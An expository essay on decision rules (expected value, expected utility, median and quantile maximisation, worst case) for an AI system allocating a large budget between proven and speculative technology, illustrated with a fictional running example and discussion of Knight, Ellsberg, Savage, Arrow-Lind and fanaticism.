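# Known or speculative technology: expected value, median and worst-case rules for an AI that allocates a large budget

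## The decision, and what makes its outcomes hard to model

Decision theory is the study of how to choose between actions whose results are uncertain. One long-standing problem is whether to invest a large sum in technology that already works and pays a modest, predictable return, or in technology that might pay many times more, pay nothing, or do damage. The problem takes a new form when a government, company or foundation gives an AI system a budget to allocate on its behalf. That body is called the system's principal. Somebody has to decide in advance how the system ranks uncertain outcomes, because on the same facts one reasonable rule would put the whole budget into the proven technology and another would put it all into the gamble.

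### Known and speculative technology

Climate policy includes both known and speculative options. Solar power is a known option, a technology with closely predictable returns, because engineers have built many solar farms and a planner can use their records to estimate the cost and output of the next one. Nuclear fusion is a speculative option because nobody has yet run a commercial fusion power station, and funding it might produce abundant clean energy or nothing. Solar geoengineering, which would reflect some sunlight back into space to cool the planet, is also speculative, and because it would alter the whole atmosphere, it could leave the world worse off than before.

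The economist Lars Peter Hansen leads a University of Chicago project on how to divide limited resources among carbon removal, solar geoengineering and fusion. According to the Climate Systems Engineering initiative's *Prudent Climate Policy in a World of Uncertainty*, each technology's potential for success and the time it might take are uncertain, and both differ between technologies. Comparing such investments still requires putting numbers on them. In *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026) treat the discovery of a fully green technology, such as fusion, as a random event. Its likelihood in any period rises in proportion to the stock of knowledge from earlier research. They chose their figures so that a simplified version of the model roughly matches the measured returns on past research spending, including major American programmes.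 They write that a more formal calibration is not feasible and ask readers to take the results as illustrations of mechanisms.

A distinction drawn by the economist Frank Knight explains why a solar farm and a first fusion plant differ in this respect. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and "uncertainty" for the kind that cannot. With a risk, the chooser knows how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past statistics. With an uncertainty, there is usually no such group, because the situation is "in a high degree unique". Knight thought uncertainty of this second kind was normal in business, and described the typical venture as a choice between a smaller reward anticipated with more confidence and a larger one anticipated with less.

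### A running example

This example and its figures are fictional. An AI system has 10 billion dollars and spends all of it on one of two options. The known option returns 1.3 dollars of benefit per dollar spent, within a range of 1.2 to 1.4. The speculative option has four possible outcomes: a large success that returns 30 dollars per dollar, a modest success that returns 1.5, a failure that returns 0, and a net harm of −4, or 4 dollars of damage per dollar spent. These figures are returns before subtracting the amount spent, which is the same for both options, so one can compare them directly.

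The system has three forecasts rather than one agreed set of probabilities for those four outcomes. Each forecast assigns a probability to every outcome, and we can imagine that the forecasts come from three competent groups of experts.

| Forecast | Large success (30) | Modest success (1.5) | Failure (0) | Net harm (−4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 25% | 55% | 5% | 4.68 |
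| B | 5% | 25% | 60% | 10% | 1.48 |
| C | 1% | 14% | 65% | 20% | −0.29 |
| Equal-weight average | 7% | 21.3% | 60% | 11.7% | 1.95 |

The last column gives the mean, or expected value, which is the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For forecast A, the mean is 0.15 × 30 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.55 × 0 + 0.05 × (−4) = 4.675, and the large success contributes 4.5 of it. In forecast B, the large success contributes 1.5, slightly more than that forecast's mean.

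That dependence on one unlikely outcome is a large part of the difficulty. Under forecast B, the speculative option beats the known one by less than 0.2 dollars per dollar spent. If the chance of a large success were 4.4 per cent instead of 5, and the chance of failure rose by the same amount, the advantage would disappear. An insurer with thousands of past claims can hope to detect a difference that small, but nobody can do so for a technology that does not exist yet.

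### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

Later writers split Knight's "uncertainty" into ambiguity and misspecification. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026), a master's thesis in mathematics, gives a clear version of this taxonomy, which Hansen and Massimo Marinacci proposed in 2016. Risk is uncertainty about the outcome when the chooser holds a single, fully specified set of probabilities. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which of several sets of probabilities is correct, assuming one of them is. Misspecification is the possibility that none of them is correct.

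The table illustrates all three kinds of uncertainty. An AI system faces risk even if it trusts forecast B completely, because it still doesn't know whether the technology will succeed. It faces ambiguity if it can't tell whether to believe A, B or C. It faces misspecification if the technology might do something the table has no column for, or if the true probabilities resemble none of the rows.

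People have long disputed whether the difference between risk and ambiguity should affect a decision. Knight himself held that it makes no practical difference in an isolated case, because a person turns an opinion into odds, expressed as a number of successes in a number of trials, and then feels the same about those odds as about any others. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage made this idea rigorous. He listed conditions that a rational person's preferences might be expected to satisfy, and proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy them acts as if using a single set of probabilities and a single scale of how good each outcome is.

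The best-known challenge to Savage came from Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist and military analyst. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion unknown to the people betting. Someone draws one ball. When people can bet on red or black for the same prize, many choose red, which has a chance of exactly one in three. They are then offered a bet on "black or yellow" or on "red or yellow", again for the same prize. Many of the same people now choose black or yellow, which has a chance of exactly two in three.

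No single set of probabilities can justify both choices, though each looks sensible on its own. Someone who prefers red to black in the first pair must think the chance of black is below one in three. The second pair only adds yellow as a winning colour to both bets, so someone who prefers "black or yellow" must think black is more likely than red, and so above one in three. Together, these preferences violate what Savage called the sure-thing principle, by which a result common to both bets should not affect the choice between them.

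Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described this behaviour as deliberate and orderly, not as a mistake. He wrote that many people act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimates indicate, even though they do not actually expect it. Formenti also defends such choices as rational, at least when the stakes are high enough. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) report in *Ever since Ellsberg* that in later experiments the aversion is mild on average and varies a great deal between people.

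An AI system built on Savage's principles would give each forecast a weight and then treat the blend as ordinary risk. Equal weights produce the bottom row of the table, with an expected value of 1.95, but they need a justification. Formenti reports an argument by Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler that equal treatment can rest on evidence, as with a symmetrical die, or on ignorance, and that the rule of splitting the probability evenly does not distinguish the two. The weights matter a good deal in the example. If B and C split the remaining weight equally, the blended expected value exceeds 1.3 only when A receives more than about 17 per cent.

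Ellsberg's urn is also easier to model than any new technology. The number of black balls must lie between 0 and 60, so the chooser can list every possible composition and be sure that the true one is included. Formenti observes that decisions about war, health or the economy rarely allow this confidence. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, consider a policy maker who has several climate models and fears that none of them is correct. Knight had allowed for something similar when he added a category for events so revolutionary and unexpected that one can hardly blame them on poor judgment.

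In the running example, the forecasts could be misspecified because they omit a fifth outcome. All three give zero probability to any harm worse than −4. Suppose the technology has a 2 per cent chance, taken from the probability of failure, of causing 40 dollars of damage per dollar spent. Every expected value in the table then falls by 0.8, and the equal-weight average drops from 1.95 to 1.15, below the known option's 1.3. No reweighting of A, B and C could have revealed this, since none of them includes the outcome. The omitted outcome might equally be a benefit that nobody has foreseen.

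The distinction between ambiguity and misspecification is useful for an AI system with a budget because the two problems call for different work. Evidence about which forecast is right reduces ambiguity. It does much less about an outcome that every forecaster has overlooked, and a system that adds forecasts one by one cannot know when the list is complete. The line between the two problems can seem arbitrary, because once somebody has thought of the fifth outcome, the system can add a forecast D that includes it, and the problem is one of ambiguity again. The mathematical finance paper *Distributionally robust portfolio maximisation and marginal utility pricing* (2021) acknowledges that the distinction "may appear artificial". It uses the term ambiguity when the candidates belong to a specific, restricted family, and misspecification when the possible errors are more diverse than that.

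People who call a technology's outcomes "unmodellable" are therefore usually talking about ambiguity and misspecification together. They cannot mean risk, because risk has known odds, however wide the range of outcomes. A lottery ticket nearly always pays nothing and occasionally pays a fortune, but its odds can be calculated. They usually accept that forecasts are possible, since experts on fusion or geoengineering can produce several, but nobody can vouch for any of them. Climate researchers use "deep uncertainty" in much the same sense, and Hansen and Sargent (2023), in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, analyse it as a combination of ambiguity and misspecification. Barnett and colleagues handle the two separately in their calculations. To account for ambiguity, they start with 144 equally weighted climate models and let the weights shift towards the less favourable ones. To account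 for misspecification, they allow for the possibility that their probability of a technological breakthrough is wrong.

### Mean, median and worst case

Even a system that has settled on one set of probabilities still needs a way to turn four possible outcomes into a ranking. The expected value uses every outcome and counts every dollar the same. A principal may value some dollars more than others, since the first billion dollars of benefit can meet more pressing needs than the three-hundredth. Economists therefore assign each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is, which need not rise in proportion to dollars. Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of those numbers.

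Suppose a principal counts returns between 0 and 1.5 at face value, but values a return of 30 at only 5 and a harm of −4 at −8. Under forecast A, the expected utility of the speculative option is 0.15 × 5 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.05 × (−8), or about 0.73, compared with 1.3 for the known option. To this principal, the speculative option is worth the same as a guaranteed 73 cents per dollar, although its expected value is 4.68. Economists call that guaranteed amount the certainty equivalent.

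A chooser is risk-averse if it prefers receiving a gamble's average payoff for certain to taking the gamble, and risk-neutral if it is indifferent between the two. A risk-neutral chooser maximises expected value. Risk aversion differs from the caution of Ellsberg's bettors. Every bet on his urn pays the same prize or nothing, so how the bettors value large prizes relative to small ones cannot explain their choices.

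The median and the worst case each reflect little of the table. The median is the middle outcome, with half the probability on either side. In forecast A, net harm and failure together account for 60 per cent of the probability, so the halfway point falls within failure and the median is 0, as it is in forecasts B and C. The worst case is the lowest outcome, whatever its probability, so it is −4 under all three forecasts, even though net harm is four times as likely in C as in A.

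Applied to the whole budget, these measures favour different options. The known option has a mean and median benefit of about 13 billion dollars, and a benefit of 12 billion at worst. The speculative option has a mean benefit of about 19.5 billion dollars under the equal-weight average, a median of zero, and a worst case of 40 billion dollars of harm. A system that maximises expected value using the equal-weight average would choose the speculative option. It would also do so using forecast A or B alone, but not C. A system that uses the median or the worst case would choose the known option.

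## The case for maximising expected value

An AI system that maximises expected value using the equal-weight average would put all 10 billion dollars into the speculative option, even though that option has about a 72 per cent chance of failing or causing net harm. Defenders of the rule accept this because they think a good enough outcome can be worth a high chance of losing. Their best-known argument is a mathematical one about expected utility, which ranks options the same way as expected value only if the principal values every dollar equally.

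### What the theorems prove

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what follows if someone's choices between gambles are consistent. They took the probabilities as given and set four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the chooser prefers one of them or regards them as equally good.
- Transitivity: a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
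- Continuity: if the chooser prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: a chooser who prefers A to B also prefers a lottery that yields A or C to one that yields B or C with the same probabilities.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence ranks gambles by expected utility. Only the zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

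People dispute independence more often than any other condition. Suppose an AI system prefers the known option in a straight choice, but prefers the speculative option when a coin toss will first decide whether the chosen project goes ahead. Before the toss, it would pay a small fee to exchange a claim on the known option for a claim on the speculative one. If the coin then allows the project, the system faces the straight choice again and pays a second fee to return to the claim it started with. Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump, and Carlsmith gives an example in *On expected utility, part 2*. *Why you must maximize expected utility* considers one way out, which is to violate a condition only where nobody can profit from the violation. That seems harder for an AI system with a public budget, since applicants for the money have a strong incentive to study its rule.

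Savage's theorem applies when no probabilities are given, and derives them from preferences between bets. To find the probability a chooser assigns to fusion succeeding, one can offer it a choice between two bets with the same prize, one that pays if fusion succeeds and one that pays if a ball drawn from an urn is red. One then varies the share of red balls until the chooser doesn't mind which bet it gets. If the chooser's preferences meet the theorem's conditions, the shares found this way behave as ordinary probabilities.

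Neither theorem determines which utilities or probabilities to use, and Carlsmith writes that most of the work remains with the person choosing. A principal who dreads losses can satisfy every condition and still prefer the known option, as the cautious principal in the earlier example did. The theorems therefore support maximising expected utility, but maximising expected dollars needs a further argument that every dollar gained or lost should count equally.

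### Why three forecasts become one

An expected-value maximiser gives ambiguity no special treatment. It acts on the average of the forecasts, which puts the chance of a large success at 7 per cent. If it must choose now, it treats that chance the same as a 7 per cent chance on a fair roulette wheel. The disagreement between the forecasts would matter only if the system could learn which one was right before spending the money.

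Ellsberg's bettors would object, since they prefer known odds. The American decision theorist Howard Raiffa answered Ellsberg in 1961. He argued that someone who dislikes betting on black can toss a fair coin and bet on black if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. Sixty of the 90 balls are black or yellow, so this gives exactly a one-in-three chance of winning, whatever the proportion of the two colours. The bettor can therefore turn unknown odds into known ones at no cost, which weakens the case for paying to avoid the unknown ones. Real technologies rarely allow this, because no coin toss can make the chance that fusion succeeds equal to the chance that it fails.

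Carlsmith has a more general reply to people who refuse to estimate a probability. A gardener wants to go for a walk but has heard a rumour that deer are nearby and may eat the garden. If the gardener values the garden at ten walks, an expected-utility calculation favours going only when the chance of deer is below 10 per cent. The gardener may say that nobody can know that chance, but will still either go or stay, and so act as if it were below or above 10 per cent. Similarly, if a system keeps the average probabilities of all outcomes except large success and failure, and still turns down the speculative option, it is acting as if a large success had a probability below about 4.8 per cent.

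As Carlsmith states, this argument applies only to choosers who want to act consistently with expected-utility theory. Ellsberg's bettors don't want to, so it gives them no reason to change. But it does show that declining to state a probability is not a neutral position for anyone who accepts the theory.

Averaging also makes the decision fragile. The choice depends on the weight given to forecast A, and, with the average probabilities held fixed, it switches to the known option if the large success returns less than about 20.7 dollars per dollar instead of 30. Estimates for an untried technology could easily be wrong by that much. A defender can answer that little is lost if the return falls just below the threshold. If the large success returned 20, the speculative option would have an expected value of 1.25, and choosing it would lose only about half a billion dollars of expected benefit.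 But nobody knows that the error is small, and if forecast C is right, the loss is about 16 billion. The theory does allow a system to lower an estimate that rests on weak evidence, which could reverse the choice without changing the rule.

### When dollars can count at face value

Whether expected dollars are a good substitute for expected utility depends on how many people share the outcome. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of a person's wealth is equally valuable. Suppose everyone affected has 100,000 dollars and shares the benefits or harms equally. The table applies these assumptions to the running example, using the equal-weight average and treating the known option as a certain gain of 13 billion dollars.

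| People affected | Their combined wealth (dollars) | Expected utility of the known option | Expected utility of the speculative option | Certainty equivalent of the speculative option (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 billion | 0.122 | 0.067 | 7 billion |
| 10 million | 1,000 billion | 0.0129 | 0.0168 | 17 billion |
| 100 million | 10,000 billion | 0.0013 | 0.0019 | 19 billion |

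With 1 million people, net harm would cost each of them 40,000 dollars, or two-fifths of their wealth, and the known option wins comfortably. With 10 million people, it would cost each of them 4,000 dollars, and the speculative option wins. The better option changes when the group's combined wealth reaches about 300 billion dollars. The same expected-utility rule can therefore favour either taking or avoiding the same gamble, depending on the size of the group. As the group grows, the value the rule gives the gamble approaches its expected value of 19.5 billion dollars.

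In *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind used this effect to make a general argument about governments. The amount a person would pay to avoid a small risk rises roughly with the square of its size. If n taxpayers share a project equally, each bears 1/n of the risk and would pay about 1/n² as much to avoid it as one person bearing it all. The total across all n taxpayers is therefore about 1/n of the original amount, which becomes negligible in a large population. Gardner (1979), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, quotes their conclusion that "the government should ignore uncertainty in evaluating public investments". Arrow and Lind stressed that the result comes from spreading one project's risk over many people. It does not require the government to hold many projects whose gains and losses offset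 each other.

That makes the argument attractive for the running example, in which all the money goes to a single technology. But it requires that each person's share shrink towards zero as the population grows, and that the project's returns be independent of people's other income. Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, gave a shorter proof and concluded that the theorem applies only in extremely restricted circumstances. Investments in infrastructure and basic industries tend to do well or badly along with the national economy, which breaks the independence condition. Taxes can also break it. If the government uses a project's returns to lower the income tax rate, people with higher incomes gain more, so each person's gain depends on their income.

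Foldes and Rees raise another objection that matters more here. People do not divide a public good such as clean air between them, so its effect on each person does not shrink as the population grows. The same is true of public harms. If solar geoengineering disrupted rainfall across a continent, a larger population would not reduce the damage to each farmer. Some losses also fall on small groups whom the government may never compensate. The argument is therefore strongest for a technology whose gains and losses are money that a treasury can share out, and weak for one that might damage the climate.

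Spreading the risk does not correct a wrong estimate of the average outcome either. If the technology had the 2 per cent chance of severe damage described earlier, the known option would be better even for a very large population sharing the outcome.

### Repetition and hits

Another argument for expected value is that, by the law of large numbers, the average result of many independent gambles tends towards their expected value. In the running example, a single speculative investment beats the known option only about 28 per cent of the time. If the system instead divided its money equally between 100 unrelated technologies, each with the same odds, together they would beat the known option about 79 per cent of the time. With 1,000 technologies, they would beat it more than 99 per cent of the time.

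The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, built its policy on a similar idea. In a 2016 essay, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky called the approach "hits-based giving", by analogy with venture capital, where a few large successes pay for many failures. He regarded a hypothetical grant of 1 million dollars that would certainly prevent 500 deaths as no more promising than one of the same size with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing, and no less. His examples of past hits included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution in crop yields, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the early research behind the contraceptive pill.

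Karnofsky argued that demanding strong evidence or a high probability of success would rule out most projects of this kind. He acknowledged that his examples might suffer from survivorship bias, because people remember the gambles that succeeded. He also recommended estimating how much damage a project could do if it were misguided, and using that estimate to decide how much to investigate first. His 90 per cent chance of failure is a chance of achieving nothing, whereas the speculative option has a 12 per cent chance of doing four dollars of damage for every dollar spent. The successes in a portfolio of such projects would have to make up for the damage as well as the failures.

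Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, supports the long-run argument but finds the usual version flawed. He imagines a disease that has infected 1,000 people. One response has an even chance of saving all of them or none, and the other is certain to save 400. Over 100 independent outbreaks, the risky response has only a 2.8 per cent chance of saving no more people than the safe one. But an official may face only one such outbreak. A risk-averse person also gives bad results extra weight by definition, so may not be persuaded by hearing that they are unlikely.

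Zhao's improved version treats each decision as part of a long series of different decisions, which one person makes over a lifetime or many people make together. He argues that everyone except the extraordinarily risk-averse would prefer a series in which every choice maximises expected value, and that the preferred series should guide each choice within it. This argument suits an AI system that makes thousands of modest grants, but it suits a single 10-billion-dollar commitment less well, since the rest of the series may be too small to make up for a loss of that size. It also weakens if the decisions share a flaw, as they would if many copies of one AI system all made the same bet.

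How bets are sequenced also matters. *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization*, an online essay about how much to bet, compares two people who each take 100 dollars to a casino. Each bet has a 60 per cent chance of doubling the stake and a 40 per cent chance of losing it. Alice buys 100 separate one-dollar tickets, so she can rely on coming away with close to the average, about 120 dollars. Bob can buy only one ticket per round and stakes everything each time. After ten rounds, his expected wealth is about 619 dollars, but his chance of having any money at all is about 0.6 per cent.

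A commenter on that essay defended Bob by arguing that someone who valued each dollar equally would welcome the gamble and regret nothing after losing. On this view, Bob looks foolish because hardly anybody has such a utility function. That is a good defence of expected utility, but it gives a principal little reason to tell an AI system to value every dollar equally and stake the whole budget repeatedly. The essay calls for a future superintelligent AI system to recognise which kind of game it is playing, and not to bet the future of humanity double or nothing.

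### A choice made only once

The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people do not live long enough to reach the long run. According to Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020), Monton argues that someone who cares how their one life actually goes has good reason not to maximise expected value. Wilkinson finds this persuasive for choices about one's own life but less so for moral choices, because how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people. If they all maximise expected value, many of their gambles will pay off.

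Carlsmith's argument does not rely on the long run. He considers a single choice between certainly saving one life and a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000, and gives three reasons for taking the chance. One is that a small probability can be broken down into a series of larger ones. Most people would choose a coin toss that saves five lives or none over certainly saving one. Suppose someone is always indifferent between saving some number of lives for certain and a coin toss that saves twice as many or none. After seven tosses in a row, they must be indifferent between certainly saving one life and a chance of about 0.8 per cent of saving 128. The original gamble offers a higher chance of saving more people, so they should prefer it to certainly saving one.

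Carlsmith's next argument uses an urn with 100 numbered balls, where drawing ball 1 saves all 1,000 people. Balls 1 and 2 are equally likely to be drawn, so assigning Bob to ball 2 instead of ball 1 doesn't change the value of the gamble. Reassigning people one at a time in this way eventually puts ten on each ball, so that every draw saves ten people. If each move was neutral, the original gamble is as good as saving ten people for certain, which is better than saving one. Finally, he supposes that 1,000 people are drowning and that the safe option would save one of them at random. Each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of survival under the safe option and a 1 per cent chance under the gamble, so they would all want the rescuer to gamble.

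Rearranging the running example in the same way would turn the speculative option into a benefit of 19.5 billion dollars in every case, against 13 billion for the known option. But Carlsmith's urn contains only rescues, while the speculative option also includes 40 billion dollars of harm. The rearrangement therefore works only if a dollar of benefit to one person cancels a dollar of damage to another. The argument from what everyone would want also fails if the people exposed to the harm are not those who stand to gain. Carlsmith describes lives and urns as the easy case for the theory, and adds that hesitation about real gambles sometimes reflects considerations that a simple estimate leaves out. One reader commented on his essay that they were reluctant because they doubted the chance was really 1 per cent, and that they found the gamble much more attractive once they imagined being sure.

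### Tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs

If a large enough payoff can justify taking a 7 per cent chance, it seems that a larger one could justify taking a one-in-a-trillion chance. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the prize by ten and cut the chance of winning by only 0.1 per cent. After accepting 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of winning an unimaginably long life and dies that night.

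Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how good gambles are must have one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory ranks an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large payoff above any sure thing. On a timid theory, for some payoffs, no increase, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in probability. The remaining theories violate transitivity, so A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Expected value is reckless whenever there is no limit to how good payoffs can be. Wilkinson calls recklessness fanaticism and defends it.

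The usual way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on utility, which keeps the expected-utility theorems intact but makes the theory timid. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the problem with a raffle that gives a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Changing the prize so that it saves 10,000 people 99 times in 100, and 999 otherwise, looks like a clear improvement. After 1,000 such changes, each saving ten times as many people in the 99-in-100 case and one fewer in the other, the raffle gives a 9.9 per cent chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves no one. A timid theory that prefers the original raffle to this one must reject at least one of the improvements.

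A limit on utility can also make a decision depend on remote facts that the chooser cannot affect. If good lives in distant galaxies had already brought the universe close to the limit, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would add almost no utility. Wilkinson makes a similar point about events in ancient Egypt and defends it against later criticism in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2023).

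Monton prefers to ignore outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the result then depends on how finely one describes the outcomes, since "ten happy years" covers countless slightly different lives, each very improbable. They revise the rule to ignore only the extreme ends of the distribution, but still consider it implausible. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version either produces similarly fanatical verdicts or makes preferences circular.

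Fanaticism also has drawbacks. Barrett argues in *In Defence of Moderation* that it would in practice commit people to chasing tiny chances of infinite value, because nobody can be completely certain that infinite value is impossible. Eric Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, responds to the devil's bargain by treating decision theory as a tool that one can set aside when it gives bad results. A person can do that when a conclusion looks absurd, but if an AI system allocates money automatically, somebody needs to specify beforehand when it should stop calculating.

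None of this settles the running example, because 7 per cent is not a tiny probability and one can accept that gamble while rejecting fanatical ones. The problem appears when someone adds a more extreme outcome. Forecast C gives the speculative option an expected value of −0.29. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of returning 2 million dollars per dollar, perhaps by benefiting many future generations, would raise that to about 1.71 and reverse the choice. With logarithmic utility and 1,000 billion dollars of affected wealth, the same possibility adds only about 0.00001 to the expected utility, and the known option is still clearly better. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so a large enough promised payoff could still reverse the choice, but it would have to be far larger. A system that counts every dollar equally must favour whoever claims the largest payoff, unless it lowers the probability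 at least as fast as the claimed payoff grows.

### When the average has no finite value

Sometimes the probabilities of larger outcomes fall too slowly for a finite average to exist. Suppose a large success might return 30, 60, 120 or more dollars per dollar, with each doubling half as likely as the one before. If the total probability of a large success stays at 7 per cent, each further doubling the forecaster allows adds 1.05 to the expected value. The expected value is therefore infinite if there is no largest payoff, and otherwise depends largely on where the forecaster sets the limit.

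Zhao describes a similar gamble in which a donor tosses a coin until it lands tails. The donor pays to inoculate one child if the first toss is tails, and the number of children doubles with each additional toss. The expected number of children is infinite. Capping the number at ten million reduces the expected number to 12.5, which is still more than a guaranteed ten, although the gamble has a 50 per cent chance of helping just one child.

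The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that a similar problem can arise for catastrophic losses. In his argument, which he called the dismal theorem, limited evidence about how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases leaves people uncertain about the spread of possible outcomes. As a result, the probability of extreme warming falls slowly as the damage increases. If losses also become worse without limit as consumption approaches zero, the expected loss is infinite, and society should be willing to give up almost everything now to make the future slightly safer.

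The running example has only four outcomes, so its expected dollars are always finite, but logarithmic utility can produce the same effect. If the people affected had only 40 billion dollars between them, the net-harm outcome would leave them with nothing. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any nonzero chance of that outcome would make the speculative option lose, however large its possible benefits.

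William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that Weitzman's result depends on this combination of slowly falling probabilities and unlimited losses of utility. Limiting how bad a catastrophe can be makes the expected loss finite again. Weitzman accepted that some limit must exist, but argued that the conclusion then depends heavily on where the limit is set. An AI that maximises expected utility therefore needs its principal to decide how bad ruin is, and data about ordinary gains and losses provide very little guidance on that.

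## The case for judging by the median outcome

The median rule picks the option with the best middle outcome. Applying it requires little more than knowing which of two outcomes is better, which a principal can usually say even without being able to say how bad ruin would be or how good a spectacular success would be. The speculative option's median is 0 under all three forecasts, so an AI following the rule puts the whole budget into the known option.

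### From the median to any quantile

A quantile is the outcome at which the probabilities, added up from the worst outcome, reach a chosen level τ. Formally, the τ-quantile is the smallest value z such that the probability of an outcome of z or worse is at least τ. The median is the 50 per cent quantile. The table gives four quantiles of the speculative option's return.

| Forecast | 10% quantile | Median | 75% quantile | 95% quantile |
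|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 30 |
| B | −4 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | −4 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Equal-weight average | −4 | 0 | 1.5 | 30 |

In *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (1986), the economist Charles Manski proposed maximising a quantile as a rational alternative to maximising expected utility. He proved that someone who uses a higher quantile is at least as willing to take risks as someone who uses a lower one. In the running example, a system switches to the speculative option once its quantile is above 60 per cent under forecast A, 70 per cent under B and 85 per cent under C. It switches because of the modest success, which returns 1.5. The return of 30 does not affect the choice unless the quantile is above 85, 95 or 99 per cent respectively.

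Manski also interpreted quantiles as predictions. The median is the best single guess for minimising the average size of the error. The 10 per cent quantile is the best guess for someone who considers overestimating nine times as bad as underestimating by the same amount. The mean minimises the average squared error, and squaring gives remote outcomes their large influence over the mean.

Quantiles, including the median, depend only on the order of the outcomes. The cautious principal described earlier valued the large success less and gave extra weight to the harm, but still ranked success above failure and failure above harm, so that principal would get the same median outcome as anyone else.

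### The axioms

The economist Marzena Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, did for quantiles what Savage had done for expected utility. She set five conditions on a person's preferences:

- Ordering: the person can rank all the options consistently.
- Pivotal monotonicity: every option has a "pivotal" event, and improving the outcome of that event never makes the option worse. Changing the other outcomes makes no difference, as long as the better ones stay at least as good as the pivotal outcome and the worse ones stay no better than it.
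- Comparative probability: if a person's bets show that they think one event is likelier than another, changing what happens when neither occurs does not reverse that judgement.
- Non-degeneracy: the person strictly prefers at least one option to another.
- Event continuity: one can divide the possibilities into pieces so small that adding any one piece to an event does not overturn a strict comparison.

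Rostek proved that, given a technical condition on the set of outcomes, people satisfy these five conditions exactly when they choose by some fixed quantile. If that quantile lies strictly between 0 and 100 per cent, their choices also reveal a single set of probabilities. The five conditions do not include Savage's sure-thing principle. The distinctive condition is pivotal monotonicity, and for a median chooser evaluating the speculative option, the pivotal event is failure.

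Rostek cites a result by Christopher Chambers that gives a more direct reason to use quantiles. Chambers showed that quantiles are essentially the only rules that meet two conditions. The rule must depend only on the order of outcomes, and it must never rank one option below another if the first is at least as likely to reach every level of success. A principal who trusts its ranking of outcomes, but none of the numbers attached to them, therefore has few alternatives to quantiles.

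Some people seem to choose this way. *Dynamic economics with quantile preferences* (de Castro, Galvao and Nunes, 2025) cites an experiment in which quantiles described the behaviour of 30 to 50 per cent of individuals better than expected utility did. This doesn't show that a principal should want its AI system to do the same.

### Why a bad estimate of the tail does no harm

The strongest reason to use the median here is that nobody can estimate the speculative option's best and worst outcomes well. The median would still be 0 if a large success returned 30 million dollars per dollar instead of 30, or in the version of the example where the payoff can keep doubling and the expected value is infinite. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) makes the general point that quantile utility is always well defined, while expected utility may not be when extreme outcomes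 are too likely.

This also makes the rule harder to exploit. An applicant for the budget gains nothing by promising a larger payoff. It would have to claim that a return above 1.3 is more likely than not, and a principal can compare that claim with the applicant's past success rate. Rostek describes a similar effect in a poll about how dense a highway network should be. Nearly everyone has a reason to exaggerate if the planner will build to the average answer, but nobody gains by misreporting if the planner will build to the median, because exaggerating an answer already above the median does not change the median.

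The median is less robust to errors about the middle of the distribution. Under forecast B, a shift of 0.6 percentage points was enough to reverse the expected-value decision, but reversing the median decision takes a shift of more than 20 points from failure to success. Under forecast A, the two rules are about equally robust. The expected-value decision reverses if about 11 points move from large success to failure, and the median decision reverses if slightly more than 10 points move the other way. The median then jumps from 0 to 1.5 because no outcome lies between them.

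This protection also means forgoing large expected gains when the large payoff is real. A technology with a 49 per cent chance of returning 30 and a 51 per cent chance of returning nothing has an expected value of 14.7, but its median return is zero, so a median chooser would reject it for one with a median return of 1.3. A funder who judged each grant by its median outcome could not practise hits-based giving, which accepts that most grants will fail.

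### A 49 per cent chance of disaster

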